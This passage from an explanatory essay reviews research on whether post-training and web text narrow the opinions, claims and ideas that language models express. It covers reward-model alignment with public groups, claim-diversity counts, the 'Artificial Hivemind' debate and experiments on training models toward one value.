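Preference training could also push different companies' models in the same direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. The reward models differed a lot in how well they matched the public overall, but tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Three of the seven came from one project, which may account for some of the similarity. The similarity could also arise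 if the reward models give similar scores to all the answers to a question, since they would then all match the groups whose members are most divided.

Post-training doesn't seem to erase a model's moral concepts. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined internal representations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 base and post-trained models. They found that these representations form during pretraining and that post-training alters them selectively. This is evidence about which concepts a model can represent, not which opinions it expresses, because a model can represent loyalty well and still always give answers that oppose it.

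### How could this mislead a study of the web?

Post-training can make it look as if a corpus has narrowed a model's values when it hasn't. If a developer trains a new model on more varied text than the last one but applies stronger preference training, the new chatbot may express fewer opinions than the old one, and a critic could easily blame the decline of the web. Post-training can also hide a real loss. Suppose one base model has learned the pilot's outlook and another hasn't. If post-training then teaches both to weigh hydroelectric power against fish stocks whenever somebody mentions a dam, comparing the two chatbots will show no difference.

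A study of the web's influence should therefore compare base models, ideally several generations from one developer. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* includes such a comparison for Alibaba's Qwen models. Over successive generations, the base models matched human behaviour better, while the gap between them and their post-trained versions grew. If a shrinking web were making models less representative of people, one might have expected the base models to match human behaviour less well. They could still have lost rare outlooks without the loss showing in an average score. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for the leading commercial systems, because the developers don't release the base models.

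### How varied are the claims that models make?

The studies so far used questions with a fixed set of answers, which can't reveal views the survey writers didn't think of. Wright and colleagues instead let models write freely and counted the distinct claims in their responses. They tested 27 models from OpenAI and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. All had been through post-training. The models wrote about 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 concerned historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

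A language model listed the claims in each answer, one three-sentence passage at a time. In a check, it missed roughly one claim for every four passages. Software then grouped claims that implied each other, so that "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" counted once. Comparing every pair of the 70 million claims would have taken far too long, so the software compared each claim only with the six most similar ones. In an earlier trial, those six included 98% of the matches found among the ten most similar. The results are effective numbers of claims (D_1, or Hill–Shannon diversity) at equal sample coverage.

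Diversity rose from late 2022 to 2025 in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. The best system averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, while the top Google results averaged 3,110, or 19% more. Most systems were much further behind. Models averaged about 940 when working from memory and about 1,600 when the researchers supplied passages from web pages with the request.

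Part of the rise over time could come from longer or more detailed answers, which cover obscure points after the obvious ones. Patient readers would benefit, but it wouldn't mean that the models' first points had become less conventional.

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. For models working from memory, the researchers estimated about 1,130 effective claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. They suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material on a given topic. If so, a large model may have learned more rare text than a small one but produce less of it. Errors could also explain part of the difference, because the method counts false claims as well as true ones. If small models make more mistakes, and different ones each time, they will look more diverse.

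The country topics come closest to showing whose writing the models' answers reflect. For eight countries, Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims against Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language, then measured the diversity of the matched claims. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five countries, and local-language Wikipedia for none. Topics about the United States were better represented than topics about any other country.

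We would expect this if the model had learned English-language accounts of other places from a corpus dominated by English text. But the researchers also asked every question in English, which would favour English accounts even if the model had also learned the local ones. They left out Saudi Arabia because its local Wikipedia articles had so little content, and smaller differences in length could also affect the other comparisons.

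Supplying web pages increased the diversity of answers most on topics where the search results were themselves most diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across the twelve countries and the general topics. This shows that narrower source text can lead to narrower answers, at least when the text is in the model's context. It does not show whether narrower training text has the same effect.

Unusual voices were unlikely to appear in this study because the researchers chose only topics with a reasonably full English Wikipedia article. They acknowledge that this excludes niche subjects.

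### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that models often give similar answers to open-ended requests, even when the models are different. They had each model answer 100 requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, 50 times each. They then used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, where 1 means identical. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to fall into two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

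These figures looked alarming because they were compared with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary. In Jiang and colleagues' data, they found pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7.

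Converting these figures to effective numbers shows that the measure has a narrow range here. By Leinster and Cobbold's measure at order 2, 50 answers with an average similarity of 0.8 are as diverse as about 1.2 completely different answers. If all 50 expressed different ideas, with a similarity of 0.7, they would still count as only 1.4.

The original finding was partly right. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all the pairs that answered the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, which avoids embeddings. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers from 15 mostly newer models. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, it appeared in 85%, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.9. The two-cluster description was wrong, since the weaver was just one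 of many minor alternatives, but the answers did concentrate on a single idea, if anything more strongly than two equal clusters would have.

Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried. The river is an ancient comparison for time, and people might well choose it more often than any other. Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but gave up on them because they suspected that models had written most of them.

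These findings conflict less with those of Wright and colleagues than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues repeated one request many times, while Wright and colleagues made 200 different requests about each topic and broke the answers into small claims. A model can give similar answers each time it gets the same request and still make many different claims across 200 requests. The trends over time may differ too. In Schaeffer and colleagues' newer set of models, answers from one model to one request had an average similarity of 0.805, about the level that Jiang and colleagues had reported. The requests weren't the same, but this result gives no sign that models have become less repetitive when answering the same request, which is the kind of repetition that affects somebody who asks once and reads one answer.

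Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, post-training and contamination with other models' output among the possible causes but don't determine which is responsible, so their results can't be used as evidence that the web has narrowed. Metaphors and marketing slogans are also only loosely related to values. A model might always compare time to a river and still express an unusual range of opinions about how people should use their time.

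### Does it matter, if the model can voice a rare view when asked?

One objection to much of this evidence is that a narrow default does little harm if users can change it. Someone who wants the case against perpetual trusts can ask for it, and a capable model will probably write a good one. The results on estimation support this, since some post-trained models described the range of opinion better than their base versions did. People who already know what to ask for can still get views that a model has learned but seldom produces by default.

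Dierking and colleagues tested whether models can still express a value when instructed to, after heavy training to favour its opposite. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then instructed them to answer according to the other. At the start, the models followed instructions for either side well. As training went on, they chose the favoured side by default and increasingly chose it even when instructed to choose the other, including on subjects not covered in the training.

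The models were mostly not refusing. They also increasingly failed when asked only to identify which answer expressed the opposing value. In the model where both abilities had fallen almost to zero, a small amount of extra training on identifying the answers raised both to over 90% and hardly changed the model's default. This suggests the model still had the knowledge in some form. However, the extra training included correct answers for both sides, and its questions resembled the test, so it may have retaught part of the distinction.

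Real post-training combines many goals and seldom pushes a model this hard in one direction. The ability to argue in free text also lasted longer than the ability to pick the right option. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow default can become an inability to express other values, but it doesn't show that this has happened in the chatbots people use. It also tested only values that have been written about extensively. A model might sooner lose an outlook that appeared in just forty essays in its training data.

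The usual reply to the objection is that most people read whatever a model says first. The strength of this reply depends on how often people ask for something else, which these experiments didn't measure. A further problem is that even inquisitive users can request only what they can describe. Someone deciding whether to support a new dam may ask for the arguments on both sides, and will probably read about electricity, farmland and salmon. They are unlikely to ask whether it is wrong to make decisions that outlive us, because the idea has never occurred to them.

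A prompt can ask for something unusual without saying what. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such prompts when asking models for metaphors, including one that told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something different. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 34%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The prompts also produced many more answers that the labelling model couldn't classify, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted. It is therefore unclear whether asking for originality brought in ideas that the models would otherwise have left out.

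Developers could instead change the default. Dierking and colleagues propose training in which the developer decides how often each perspective should appear and penalises the model when its answers drift from that mix. In two small trials, the model's answers on one pair of opposed values moved closer to the chosen mix while it learned to favour one side of another pair. But even if the mix gives minorities a generous share, somebody has to write down the perspectives first, so the pilot's would be included only if the developer had heard of it.
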